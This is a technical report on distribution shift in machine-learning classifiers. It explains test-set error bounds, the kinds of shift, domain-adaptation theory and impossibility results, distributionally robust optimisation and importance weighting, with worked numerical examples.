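# Distribution shift: why good accuracy on a test set does not guarantee robustness

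## What a held-out test score promises and how data can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a machine-learning model and the data on which people later test or use it. Developers usually measure a model's quality by its accuracy on examples they kept out of training, but that score describes only how well the model does on data of the same kind. The same model can do far worse on photographs from a different camera or scans from a different hospital. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 82 studies, reports that imaging models frequently fail when they are used with new hospitals, scanners or patient populations.

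A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". To build one, developers collect examples with known labels and split them into a training set, from which the classifier learns its internal settings, and a test set, which they leave alone until training is over. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes a third part, the validation set, which developers use to monitor progress during training. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) summarizes the practice as allowing developers to do anything with the training set and ranking models by their results on the test set.

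The examples come from a process that produces some inputs and labels more often than others. Its distribution, P(x, y), gives the probability that input x occurs with label y. The same input can have different labels. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) uses the example of predicting rain from air pressure and cloud cover. Of two days with identical readings, one can be rainy and the other dry, and the distribution includes how likely each outcome is.

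A loss function assigns a number to each prediction, usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one when the model is a classifier. Risk is the average loss over the whole distribution, so with this loss it equals the probability of a mistake, as Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) set out in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. True accuracy is one minus the risk. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would require all the data that P could produce, so we estimate it with a test set.

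### How close the estimate is

The argument for trusting the estimate is a coin-flipping argument. Take a classifier that no longer changes, and draw n test examples independently from P. On each one the classifier errs with the same unknown probability, its true error, so counting its mistakes is like counting heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The count follows the binomial distribution, and large departures from the expected number are rare. Langford derives from this a simple guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test set,

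|true error − test error| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

The formula holds for every distribution and every classifier, however complicated. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the margin is about 1.358/√n, the form *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) uses. With 10,000 images, that is 1.4 percentage points either way.

That margin has to cover the worst case, but the score of a classifier that is usually right varies less from one test set to the next. The textbook interval, which Oberlin College teaches in its course notes, accounts for this by using the measured accuracy p in its margin, 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n ). For 9,500 right answers out of 10,000, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.4 percentage points, so the true accuracy on P plausibly lies between 94.6% and 95.4%. More exactly, if developers kept drawing fresh test sets from P and computing the interval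 for each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true accuracy.

Langford rightly dislikes this shortcut for very good classifiers. After zero mistakes, it gives an interval of zero width, as though the classifier were perfect. After 10,000 correct answers and no mistakes, the exact binomial calculation still allows a true error rate of up to about 0.03%. With 500 mistakes, the two methods give nearly the same interval.

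The guarantee depends on two conditions. The first is that the developers commit to the classifier before they see the test examples. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) gives two classical bounds, for use in simulations, that show how much this matters. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, as before, the true error of a fixed classifier exceeds the measured error by at most 1.2 percentage points. If the developers instead use those same examples to choose the best classifier among all those that compare a weighted sum of ten input numbers with a threshold, the bound rises to 28 points. This second bound is deliberately pessimistic because it has to hold for every such classifier at once, but it explains why people hold data out. Reusing one test set through many rounds of development weakens the same condition more slowly because, as Castro and colleagues warn, information leaks from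 the test set into training.

The other condition is that the test examples are drawn from P independently. Langford calls this the only unverifiable assumption in the theory. It often holds only roughly. For example, today's weather resembles yesterday's, so a hundred consecutive days count as fewer than a hundred independent tests.

P produced the photographs in the training and test sets. Let Q be a different distribution, such as the photographs that users will upload next year. The argument doesn't involve Q, so testing on ten million images from P would narrow the interval to about a hundredth of a point but leave accuracy on Q as unknown as before. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard test as a narrow guarantee, valid for new samples from exactly the same distribution as the training set. Researchers call P the source and Q the target.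 Accuracy on held-out data from P is in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and the 0.4 points apply only to this. Accuracy on data from Q is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

"Q differs from P" covers everything from a new camera to a new disease. To be more specific, statisticians split the distribution into two factors, and they can do it in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

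In the first version an input arrives with probability P(x), and then a label follows with probability P(y|x), the probability of y given that the input is x. In the second a class comes up with probability P(y), and then the class produces an input: first the disease, then the symptoms. Both describe the same data. The three standard kinds of shift each change one factor and hold its partner fixed, as a compact table in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lays out:

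- Covariate shift: P(x) P(y|x) becomes Q(x) P(y|x). The inputs change in frequency, and the labelling of each input stays the same.
- Label shift: P(y) P(x|y) becomes Q(y) P(x|y). The classes change in frequency, and the inputs within each class stay the same.
- Concept shift: P(x) P(y|x) becomes P(x) Q(y|x). The inputs stay the same, and their correct labels change.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates covariate shift in its section "Environment and Distribution Shift" with a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to label cartoons of them. The labelling rule stays the same, since a cartoon cat is still a cat, but the new inputs look very different from the training data.

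Shifts of this kind can be much milder than that and still reduce accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of daytime pictures and 70% of night-time ones. If one test picture in ten is from the night, its accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70%, or 95.2%. In a place where half the pictures are from the night, its accuracy drops to 84%. The classifier and the pictures within each group haven't changed, but the original test set gave little weight to night-time pictures, where the classifier was weak.

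Label shift affects a diagnostic test when a disease becomes rarer, or when doctors move the test from a specialist clinic to the general public. The proportions of sick and healthy people change, but each group looks the same as before. Suppose a test gives the right result for 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people, and 1,000 people take it.

| | 500 of 1,000 are sick | 10 of 1,000 are sick |
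|---|---|---|
| Sick people with a positive result | 450 | 9 |
| Healthy people with a positive result | 50 | 99 |
| Precision (share of positive results that are correct) | 450 / 500 = 90% | 9 / 108 ≈ 8% |
| Accuracy (share of all results that are correct) | 900 / 1,000 = 90% | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |

A positive result nearly always means disease in the clinic, but in the general public eleven out of twelve positive results are false alarms, which the accuracy figure doesn't show. As González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) explain in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, the test still catches the same share of sick people and wrongly flags the same share of healthy people, because the inputs within each class are distributed as before. But P(y|x), here the chance that a person with a positive result is sick, changes. Anyone who knows the new proportions of sick and healthy people can correct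 for them.

Accuracy held steady in this example only because the test is equally good on both classes. A test that correctly classifies 95% of sick people and 85% of healthy people is also 90% accurate in the clinic, but only about 85% accurate in the general public. A test that labels everyone healthy goes from 50% accuracy to 99%. So accuracy can fall, stay level or rise under label shift, and a rise doesn't necessarily mean the test is useful.

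Under concept shift, the labelling itself changes. Dive into Deep Learning mentions categories less settled than "cat", such as job titles, the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, and the names Americans use for soft drinks, which vary by region. In the extreme case, if "cat" and "dog" swapped meanings while every picture stayed the same, a classifier with 95% accuracy would drop to 5%. Nobody could detect that change by looking at the pictures alone. Label shift also altered P(y|x) in the table above, but there "sick" kept its meaning and only the odds changed.

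A change of annotators can have the same effect. If a second team labels the same images under new instructions, P(x) stays fixed because the images are identical, but P(y|x) changes. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift. If the second team changes the labels on 5% of a test set, the classifier's predictions stay the same, but its score can move by up to five points in either direction, more than ten times the sampling margin for 10,000 images. A test score always measures agreement with some labelling procedure. Castro and colleagues point out that a tumour-imaging model trained on radiologists' outlines learns to reproduce the way radiologists draw, and those outlines may differ from the true anatomy.

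How the labels were produced partly determines which kind of shift is plausible. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term covariate shift for problems in which the input determines the label, and label shift for problems in which the class produces the input. Castro and colleagues distinguish the two by asking whether editing the image could have changed the label. Retouching a photograph of a mole might have changed the answer of a dermatologist who called it "suspicious" after looking at the photograph, but it would not have changed a biopsy result. The same set of photographs can therefore belong to either type of problem, depending on whether the labels came from dermatologists or biopsies.

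Researchers use these terms inconsistently. González and colleagues collected several other names for label shift, including prior probability shift, target shift and class-distribution shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found published definitions of covariate shift that contradict each other, with one requiring P(y|x) to change and the others requiring it to stay fixed. The categories can also overlap. When the input fully determines the label, a change in class frequencies leaves P(y|x) unchanged, so it counts as both label shift and covariate shift.

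Real changes seldom fit just one of these types. Castro and colleagues imagine a tumour-outlining model trained on scans from a high-resolution research scanner, mostly of older patients, and then used in ordinary clinics with weaker scanners. The image quality changes, and because the patients' ages differ, so do the look of the brain and the mix of tumour types. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that covariate shift and label shift remain the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with, and that critics find each insufficient on its own for common tasks. Developers also can't easily check these assumptions. For label shift, González and colleagues concede that it is hard in practice to verify that P(x|y) stays fixed.

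### Natural shift and adversarial changes

The shifts described so far are natural shifts, meaning that they arise without anyone trying to fool the classifier. Miller and colleagues study several, including animal photographs from camera traps in new locations, where angle, lighting and background differ, and satellite images from later years. An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate alteration of an input to make a model err, and is often too small for people to notice. An attacker tailors the alteration to the classifier, searching for the one that does the most damage, while a new camera trap takes the same pictures whichever model will label them. Good accuracy under one kind of shift is therefore weak evidence of good accuracy under the other.

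Some cases fall between natural shift and deliberate attack. Researchers add artificial fog or random noise to test images, which is deliberate but isn't aimed at a particular model. Spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter, but the resulting change in the mail it receives resembles gradual drift. Many papers use "robustness" to mean resistance to attack. In this report, it means keeping accuracy under natural shift unless stated otherwise.

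### ImageNet

Much of the evidence about natural shift in image classification comes from one dataset, ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the internet that held about 14 million images by 2014. In research papers, "ImageNet" usually means the subset used for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes that subset, which has 1,000 classes, 120 of them breeds of dog, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers did not release the test labels, so researchers generally use the validation images as a test set and report accuracy on those. With 50,000 images, the sampling error is below half a percentage point whatever the score. Each class has exactly 50 validation images, a balance that no stream of ordinary photographs would have, so even someone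 classifying such photographs into the same 1,000 classes should expect label shift.

The organisers found candidate images for each class by searching for its name and synonyms, in several languages, on image search engines. They then gave paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a definition of the class and asked whether each image contained an object of that class. An image entered the dataset if a convincing majority said yes. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

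Each image has one recorded label, and the standard score, top-1 accuracy, is the share of images for which the model's first answer matches that label. The workers had confirmed that the named object was in the picture, but they were not asked what else was in it. A photograph of a desk with a laptop on it may therefore be labeled only "desk", and a classifier that answers "laptop" gets no credit, although both are among the 1,000 classes.

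## Why low test error need not carry over: error bounds and impossibility results

A test score estimates a classifier's error on the source distribution P. To say anything about its error on a target distribution Q, we need a measure of how far apart P and Q are. The simplest is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event A:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

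An event is any set of labelled inputs, such as night-time pictures of cats. The distance is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

For a fixed classifier h, "h makes a mistake" is also an event. Its probability under P is the source error, err_P(h), and its probability under Q is the target error, err_Q(h). No event's probability can change by more than the distance, so

|err_Q(h) − err_P(h)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

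For every classifier and every kind of shift, the target error is at most the source error plus the distance between the source and target distributions. With a source error of 2% and a distance of 0.3, the target error is at most 32%.

A classifier can reach that limit. Suppose 2% of the pictures from P and 32% of those from Q show night scenes, and P and Q don't differ in any other way, so the distance is 0.3. A classifier that gets every daytime picture right and every night-time picture wrong has 2% error on P and 32% on Q. Improving the bound therefore requires knowing more than the distance.

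Most classifiers do much better than the bound. In the previous section's example of covariate shift, a classifier had 2% error by day and 30% by night, and the share of night-time pictures rose from 10% to 50%. The distance is 0.4 and the original error was 4.8%, so the bound on the new error is 44.8%, but the error rose only to 16%. The increase equals the distance times the gap between the day and night error rates, 0.4 × 28 = 11.2 points. The error would reach the bound only if the gap were 100 points.

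The course slides *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) give a version of the bound that separates inputs from labels. It is the sum of the source error, the total variation distance between the two input distributions, and the average difference between the two labelling rules. Under covariate shift the labelling term is zero, but the distance between the input distributions remains.

For images that distance is usually close to 1, and the bound then permits an error of nearly 100%. This is because the distance measures how easily one can tell the distributions apart. If a picture is equally likely to come from P or Q, the best possible guess about its origin is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports an experiment in which neural networks had to tell which of three image collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, a picture came from. They were right on 84.7% of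 held-out pictures, compared with 33% for guessing. If the three collections are equally common in the test, that accuracy implies an average distance of at least 0.77 between pairs of them. At that distance, a classifier with 2% source error could have 79% target error. These collections are large and diverse, and a change from photographs to cartoons would be far easier to spot.

Total variation counts every difference between two collections of pictures, though many of these differences may have no bearing on whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) object to the measure for this reason, and because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

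### A distance that depends on the classifiers

Their alternative looks only at differences that could matter to the classifiers under consideration. Let H, the hypothesis class, be the set of classifiers that a training method could produce, for example one network design with every possible setting of its weights. In the simplest case there are two labels, 0 and 1. Any two members of H, h and h′, disagree on some set of inputs, and the HΔH-divergence compares how often they disagree under P and under Q:

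d_HΔH(P, Q) = 2 × max over h, h′ in H of |P(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − Q(h(x) ≠ h′(x))|.

For every h in H, apart from sampling error,

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ.

Here λ is the lowest joint error, the smallest value of err_P(h′) + err_Q(h′) that any single classifier h′ in H achieves.

The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves this minimum. Whenever h errs on a target input, either h* errs there too or the two disagree. So err_Q(h) is at most err_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on Q. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on P by at most half the divergence. The two can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on P is at most err_P(h) + err_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound. If h errs on 2% of P, h* errs on 1% of P and 3% of Q, and half the divergence is 5 percentage points, then h errs on at most 3 + 2 + 1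 + 5 = 11% of Q.

An ordinary test set is enough to estimate the source error. The divergence doesn't depend on labels, so developers can estimate it from unlabelled pictures. They mark source pictures 0 and target pictures 1, then train a classifier to separate them. If the best classifier misclassifies a fraction a of the source pictures and a fraction b of the target pictures, the estimated divergence is 2(1 − a − b). Error rates of 20% on both give a divergence of 1.2, which adds 60 percentage points to the bound. Error rates of 50% on both, the same as random guessing, give 0. For the HΔH-divergence, the separating classifier must mark the inputs on which some pair of classifiers from H disagrees.

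The divergence is hard to estimate for neural networks. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that computing such distances takes exponential time even for halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Developers can use a good but suboptimal separating classifier, but then they underestimate the divergence, and the resulting figure may be lower than the true error.

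The allowance for sampling error is another obstacle. It grows with the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that members of H can label in every possible way. For m unlabelled inputs from each distribution and VC dimension d, Ben-David, Blitzer and co-authors give it as

4 √( (2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ).

Classifiers that split a line at one point have VC dimension 1, and even for these the allowance is 19 percentage points with 10,000 inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence. With a VC dimension of ten million, which is modest for a modern network, developers would need billions of images to bring the allowance below 100 points.

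More data of this kind can't help with λ, because λ includes the error of h* on Q, which takes labelled target data to measure. With those labels, one could measure err_Q(h) directly. A large λ may mean that the labelling changed, or that H is too simple to contain one classifier that handles both distributions. Enlarging H can lower λ, but it tends to raise the divergence. If H contains every possible classifier, half the divergence is again the total variation distance between the two input distributions.

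Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, examined 25 published bounds. Of these, 22 contain a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, even if covariate shift holds and every target input can also occur in the source. None of the original papers had computed its full bound. Breitholtz and Johansson evaluated four bounds on handwritten-digit and chest X-ray tasks built to satisfy both conditions, and all four exceeded 100% error. Some became informative when they used part of the training data to decide in advance which networks were plausible, but these guarantees apply to the average error of many randomly varied networks, not to the error of any single network.

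### What no algorithm can guarantee

These bounds apply to any classifier, including one trained without the target inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that no training method can, in general, use the target inputs to avoid the extra terms. They consider an algorithm that receives any number of labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and must produce a classifier for Q. They ask which of three assumptions the algorithm needs: covariate shift, a small HΔH-divergence, or a small λ.

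By the bound above, a small divergence is enough if λ is also small. Their first negative result is that covariate shift cannot replace the condition on λ. A version of their construction uses the whole numbers from 1 to 2,000. The source inputs are the odd numbers, all with label 0, and the target inputs are the even numbers. H contains the threshold classifiers, which give label 1 to every number below some cut-off and 0 to the rest. Any two of these disagree only on a run of consecutive numbers, in which the counts of odd and even numbers differ by at most one, so the divergence is at most 0.002. Covariate shift also holds, however the even numbers are labelled, because no number occurs in both distributions and so no number's label can differ between them.

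Suppose the even numbers either all have label 0 or all have label 1. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so whatever classifier it produces is wrong about each even number in exactly one case. The two target errors therefore add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more. More data doesn't help, because it never includes the label of an even number. The general theorem also covers algorithms that make random choices. For any algorithm and any sample sizes, some labelling gives a target error of at least 50% with probability at least one half. Assuming a small λ would rule out the harmful case, because no threshold classifier does well on both the odd and the even numbers when their labels are opposite.

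The other theorem shows that covariate shift with a small λ isn't enough either. In its example, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first 97% have label 1, the next 2% have label 0 and the last 1% have label 1 again. All target inputs lie in the range of that last 1%, where source and target points alternate, so no input belongs to both. Again, the target labels are either all 1 or all 0.

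| | Target labels all 1 | Target labels all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A good joint classifier | Label 1 everywhere | Label 1 up to 0.97, then 0 |
| Its source error | 2% | 1% |
| Its target error | 0% | 0% |

So λ is at most 2% in both cases, but the algorithm can't tell which case it faces, and its two possible target errors again add up to 100%. The small-divergence condition fails here, because Q puts all its weight on a stretch of the line where P puts 1%. A common remedy is to give more weight to source examples that resemble the target, but here that gets almost every prediction right if the target labels are 1 and almost every prediction wrong if they are 0.

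The impossibility result does not require P and Q to have no inputs in common, a case in which covariate shift is arguably an empty condition. Ben-David and colleagues note that each target input can be given a tiny probability under P without changing the outcome. The shared labelling rule would then reveal every target label eventually, but a sample of realistic size would still miss nearly all the target inputs. Ben-David and Urner later found, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, that the amount of data needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions, including a small class with a perfect classifier for the target. Photographs are an extreme case, because two of them almost never match pixel for pixel. In practice, developers also assume that similar pictures have the same label, an assumption that fails when neighbouring numbers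 have opposite labels.

A much more ordinary arrangement than the alternating numbers causes the same problem. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) uses a square cut into quarters, with the source inputs in the upper left and lower right and the target inputs in the other two. Suppose the lower-right inputs have label 1 and the upper-left ones label 0. Two simple rules, "label 1 on the right" and "label 1 at the bottom", both fit the source perfectly but disagree on every target input. In photographs, the two directions could correspond to an animal's shape and the background.

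### Making the two distributions look alike

Developers can lower two of the three terms in the bound without target labels, which suggested a way to train networks. The network learns features (the numbers it computes from an image before choosing a label) that are useful for labeling source images but have the same distribution in source and target. Domain-adversarial training does this by training a second network to predict from the features which distribution an image came from, while training the first to produce features that make this prediction fail.

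Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case where this goes as badly as possible. Source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0 and have label 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2 and have label 1 below 1½. A simple classifier that gives label 1 only between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes on either, so λ is 0.

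Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input matches the distributions, since both are then spread evenly from 0 to 1. But label 1 belongs to the upper half of this range for source inputs and the lower half for target inputs. Any classifier of the matched values labels each value correctly for one distribution and incorrectly for the other, so its source and target errors add up to 100%. A classifier with no source error now gets every target input wrong. Matching removed the divergence but raised λ from 0 to 1, and this increase could not have been detected from the source labels and target inputs.

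When features are matched, a difference in class frequencies alone can cause high target error. Suppose cats appear in half the source pictures and 90% of the target pictures. A classifier with no source error labels half the source pictures "cat". If the features are perfectly matched, it also labels half the target pictures "cat", so at least 40% of its target labels are wrong. Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound on the sum of source and target error that also holds when matching is imperfect. In this example the bound is only about 7%, and they acknowledge that it isn't always the tightest possible. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) describes methods that match features while minimizing source error as fundamentally flawed when class frequencies differ.

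Zhao and colleagues also trained networks this way on three digit-image datasets, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose digit frequencies differ. In all four source-target pairs they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. Matching therefore helped at first but did harm when taken too far. Developers without target labels would have had no direct way to tell when to stop.

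### Beyond the worst case

The impossibility theorems show that for any given algorithm, some labelling makes it fail, but not that new cameras or new hospitals produce such labellings. Nobody chooses the labels of real photographs to contradict a particular classifier. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, remark that if the true labels were the worst possible ones, classifiers would have exactly 0% accuracy on the target, which hardly ever happens.

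They used this idea to build a tighter bound. Given a trained classifier, they search for a "critic", a simple second classifier that agrees with the first on the source inputs but disagrees as much as possible on the target inputs. The bound on target error is the source error, plus the disagreement on the target minus the disagreement on the source, plus an allowance for sampling error. It holds if the true labels differ from the classifier's predictions no more than the worst critic's do. In the square with four quarters, if the classifier follows one rule, the search would find a critic that follows the other, and the bound would correctly be 100%.

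Rosenfeld and Garg tested this on 11 image datasets, including satellite and medical images. For networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, the main version of the bound held in 98.9% of the tests and differed from the true error by 15 percentage points on average. Four earlier methods for estimating the error were closer, differing by 7 to 11 points on average, but they underestimated it in 70% to 88% of the tests. For networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, the new bound held in only 75% of the tests, because such training hides the differences a critic would use.

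The bound also depends on finding a bad enough critic. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that an inadequate search makes the bound look tighter when it may be invalid. This limitation seems acceptable for a useful number, but the bound rests on a well-tested assumption and is not guaranteed, as the "almost" in the title of Rosenfeld and Garg's paper indicates.

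*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) replaces the worst case with an average. It starts from a probability for each combination of source, target and labelling rule, and measures how uncertain the target labels remain after an algorithm receives its data. This uncertainty sets a minimum average error for any algorithm. If the even numbers above are equally likely to be labelled all 0 or all 1, every algorithm has an average error of 50%. If their labels match those of their odd neighbours in 99% of such problems, copying the neighbours' labels gives an average error of 1%. These probabilities are hard to know, because data from a single source and target can't supply them.

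Other recent work still bounds the worst case, but more tightly. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed that the bound needs no separate source error term if developers change the training goal. They look for a classifier h, possibly randomized, whose disagreement with each f in H on target inputs is at most the source error of f plus a small margin. Finding h requires no target labels. When f is the best joint classifier h*, the disagreement between h and h* on Q is at most err_P(h*) plus the margin. Adding err_Q(h*) gives a target error of at most λ plus the margin.

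Suppose there is no shift and the best classifier in H has 5% error. Then λ is 10%, because it counts that error twice. The older approach guarantees an error of at most 15% and the new one at most 10%, which is still twice the best classifier's error. When there is a shift, the bound can again include a divergence term, and λ is still unavoidable in the worst case.

Other research lets the algorithm decline to answer. Klivans and colleagues compare algorithms that may reject an entire target sample with algorithms that may reject individual inputs. To rule out rejecting everything, the first kind must accept when P and Q are the same, and the second may reject only a small share of source inputs. Both assume that a single rule from a known class labels source and target perfectly, which makes λ zero. Klivans and colleagues proved that if nothing is known about the distributions, an efficient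 algorithm of the first kind can be turned into an efficient one of the second. It follows that both tasks are hard even for halfspaces, because solving either efficiently would also solve the long-standing open problem of learning a basic type of logical formula from examples. They did find an efficient method for halfspaces that works if, before receiving the target data, the algorithm can request labels for inputs it chooses.

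## Guarantees that hold under a shift when their assumptions are met

A bound that allows for every possible target distribution is usually too loose to be useful. Developers who know something about how the target differs from the source can get much stronger guarantees, often without any target labels.

### Subgroups and the worst case

The easiest case is a target that was already part of the source, such as the night-time pictures in a mixed collection. Suppose a classifier has error e on the source, and a subgroup makes up a share a of the source. The mistakes on the subgroup cannot outnumber the mistakes on the whole, so

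error on the subgroup ≤ e / a.

If a classifier has 2% error overall, its error on a subgroup that makes up a twentieth of the data can be as high as 40%. Out of 10,000 pictures, the classifier gets 200 wrong, and all 200 may be among the 500 pictures in the subgroup. The total variation bound on the subgroup's error is 97%, since the distance between the subgroup and the whole is 0.95.

The bound holds for every subgroup whose share of the data is at least a, and nobody has to name the subgroup in advance. It also holds for every target in which no labelled input is more than 1/a times as common as in the source. It is worthless for very small groups, because a classifier with 2% error overall can be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 2% of the data. The bound also doesn't cover inputs that the source never produces.

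Ordinary training lowers the average loss, which can leave the loss on a small group high. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises a worst case instead. Developers choose a set U of distributions and look for the classifier h with the smallest value of

R(h) = max over Q in U of E_Q[loss of h],

where E_Q is the average over Q. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that a certificate follows directly from this definition: on every Q in U, the average loss of h is at most R(h). One choice of U contains every distribution that makes up at least a share α of the source. R(h) is then the average loss over the worst-off α of the data, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). *DORO* (2021) includes a proof that CVaR is never below the loss on the worst group, whatever the groups are, as long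 as α is no larger than the smallest group's share.

Protecting the worst-off cases can raise the average loss. Suppose the task is to predict a number that is 0 in 90% of cases and 10 in the rest, with nothing to tell the cases apart, and the loss is the squared error. Ordinary training predicts the average, 1, for a loss of 1 on the majority and 81 on the minority. DRO with α = 0.1 predicts 5, for a loss of 25 on both, which raises the average loss from 9 to 25. Duchi and Namkoong found the same trade-off in simulations, where their robust models did worse than ordinary ones on data like the training data but better once the labelling rule had changed enough.

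If the loss counts mistakes, a classifier with overall error e has a worst error of e/α over subgroups with share α, capped at 100%, so the classifier with the fewest mistakes overall also has the best worst case. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that for a broad family of sets U, DRO ranks classifiers exactly as the ordinary error does, as long as the worst-case error is below 100%. In practice developers train with a smoother loss, but Hu and colleagues showed that DRO for two classes then amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. Their remedy is a smaller U that reflects assumptions about how the data will shift. Group DRO, a training method, does this by protecting only groups that developers have marked in the data.

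The certificate is therefore only as good as the choice of U, and Duchi and Namkoong consider how to choose U in general an open question. Their sets also exclude any target with inputs that the source cannot produce. The certificate also needs a lot of data. With 10,000 examples and α = 5%, for instance, the estimate of R(h) depends mainly on the 500 with the highest loss.

### Importance weighting

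DRO needs no data from the target. If developers have unlabelled target inputs and can assume covariate shift, they can aim at that one target. Let m(x) be the probability that a classifier errs on input x. Under covariate shift the labelling of each input stays the same, so m(x) is the same in source and target. Writing p(x) and q(x) for the probabilities of x in the source and the target, and multiplying and dividing by p(x),

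err_Q(h) = Σ q(x) m(x) = Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x)] m(x) = E_P[w(x) m(x)], with w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

So the target error is the source error with each mistake counted w(x) times. For example, suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 labelled source pictures and makes 18 mistakes on the 900 daytime pictures and 30 on the 100 night-time ones. If half the target pictures are from the night, each night-time picture gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each daytime picture a weight of 0.5/0.9, about 0.56. The weighted number of mistakes is 10 + 150 = 160 in 1,000, so the classifier's error on the target is 16%.

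Dividing by p(x) only works if every target input can also occur in the source, a condition called overlapping support. If the source had no night-time pictures, the daytime pictures would get a weight of 0.5 and the estimate would be 1% instead of 16%. No weights could fix this, because the model's mistakes on the source data give no information about its mistakes on night-time pictures.

Overlap can also exist in principle but be too thin to use. When a few examples carry most of the weight, the estimate depends on luck with those few. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

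n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

which is 360 for the 1,000 pictures above. The weighted estimate is roughly as uncertain as one from 360 unweighted pictures. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, proved that, with unlimited data, describing the inputs by more features never raises n_eff as a share of the sample. It can fall very fast. If ten independent features each reduce it to 36%, a million examples are worth 0.36¹⁰ × 1,000,000, or about 37. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) contains a related result: the more measurements there are, the more alike two populations must be overall for w(x) to stay within fixed limits.

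One response is to temper the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. In the example of day and night pictures this gives:

| Power | Share of night-time pictures after weighting | Estimated target error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 10% | 4.8% | 1,000 |
| ½ | 25% | 9% | 800 |
| 1 (full weighting) | 50% | 16% | 360 |

Tempering makes the estimate steadier but biased towards the source. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the same trade-off in training, and proposes combining models trained with weights raised to different powers instead of choosing one power. The weights can also be computed from a few learned features rather than from the full input. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) reports that this approach had the highest average target accuracy of four variants across six datasets.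 The approach's theoretical advantage depends on the features keeping everything in the input that matters for the label.

Developers also have to estimate w, since they rarely know it. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) estimated it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of both, an input with an estimated 80% chance of coming from the target gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. One of their classifiers sometimes gave an input a 100% chance of coming from the target, which made the weight infinite, so they capped its probabilities at 99%.

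### Why the weights fade in large networks

Developers can use the same weights in training by multiplying each example's loss by its weight. This helps simple models, which can't fit every example, because the weights influence where they make errors. A large network can fit every training example, which leaves no trade-off between examples for the weights to affect.

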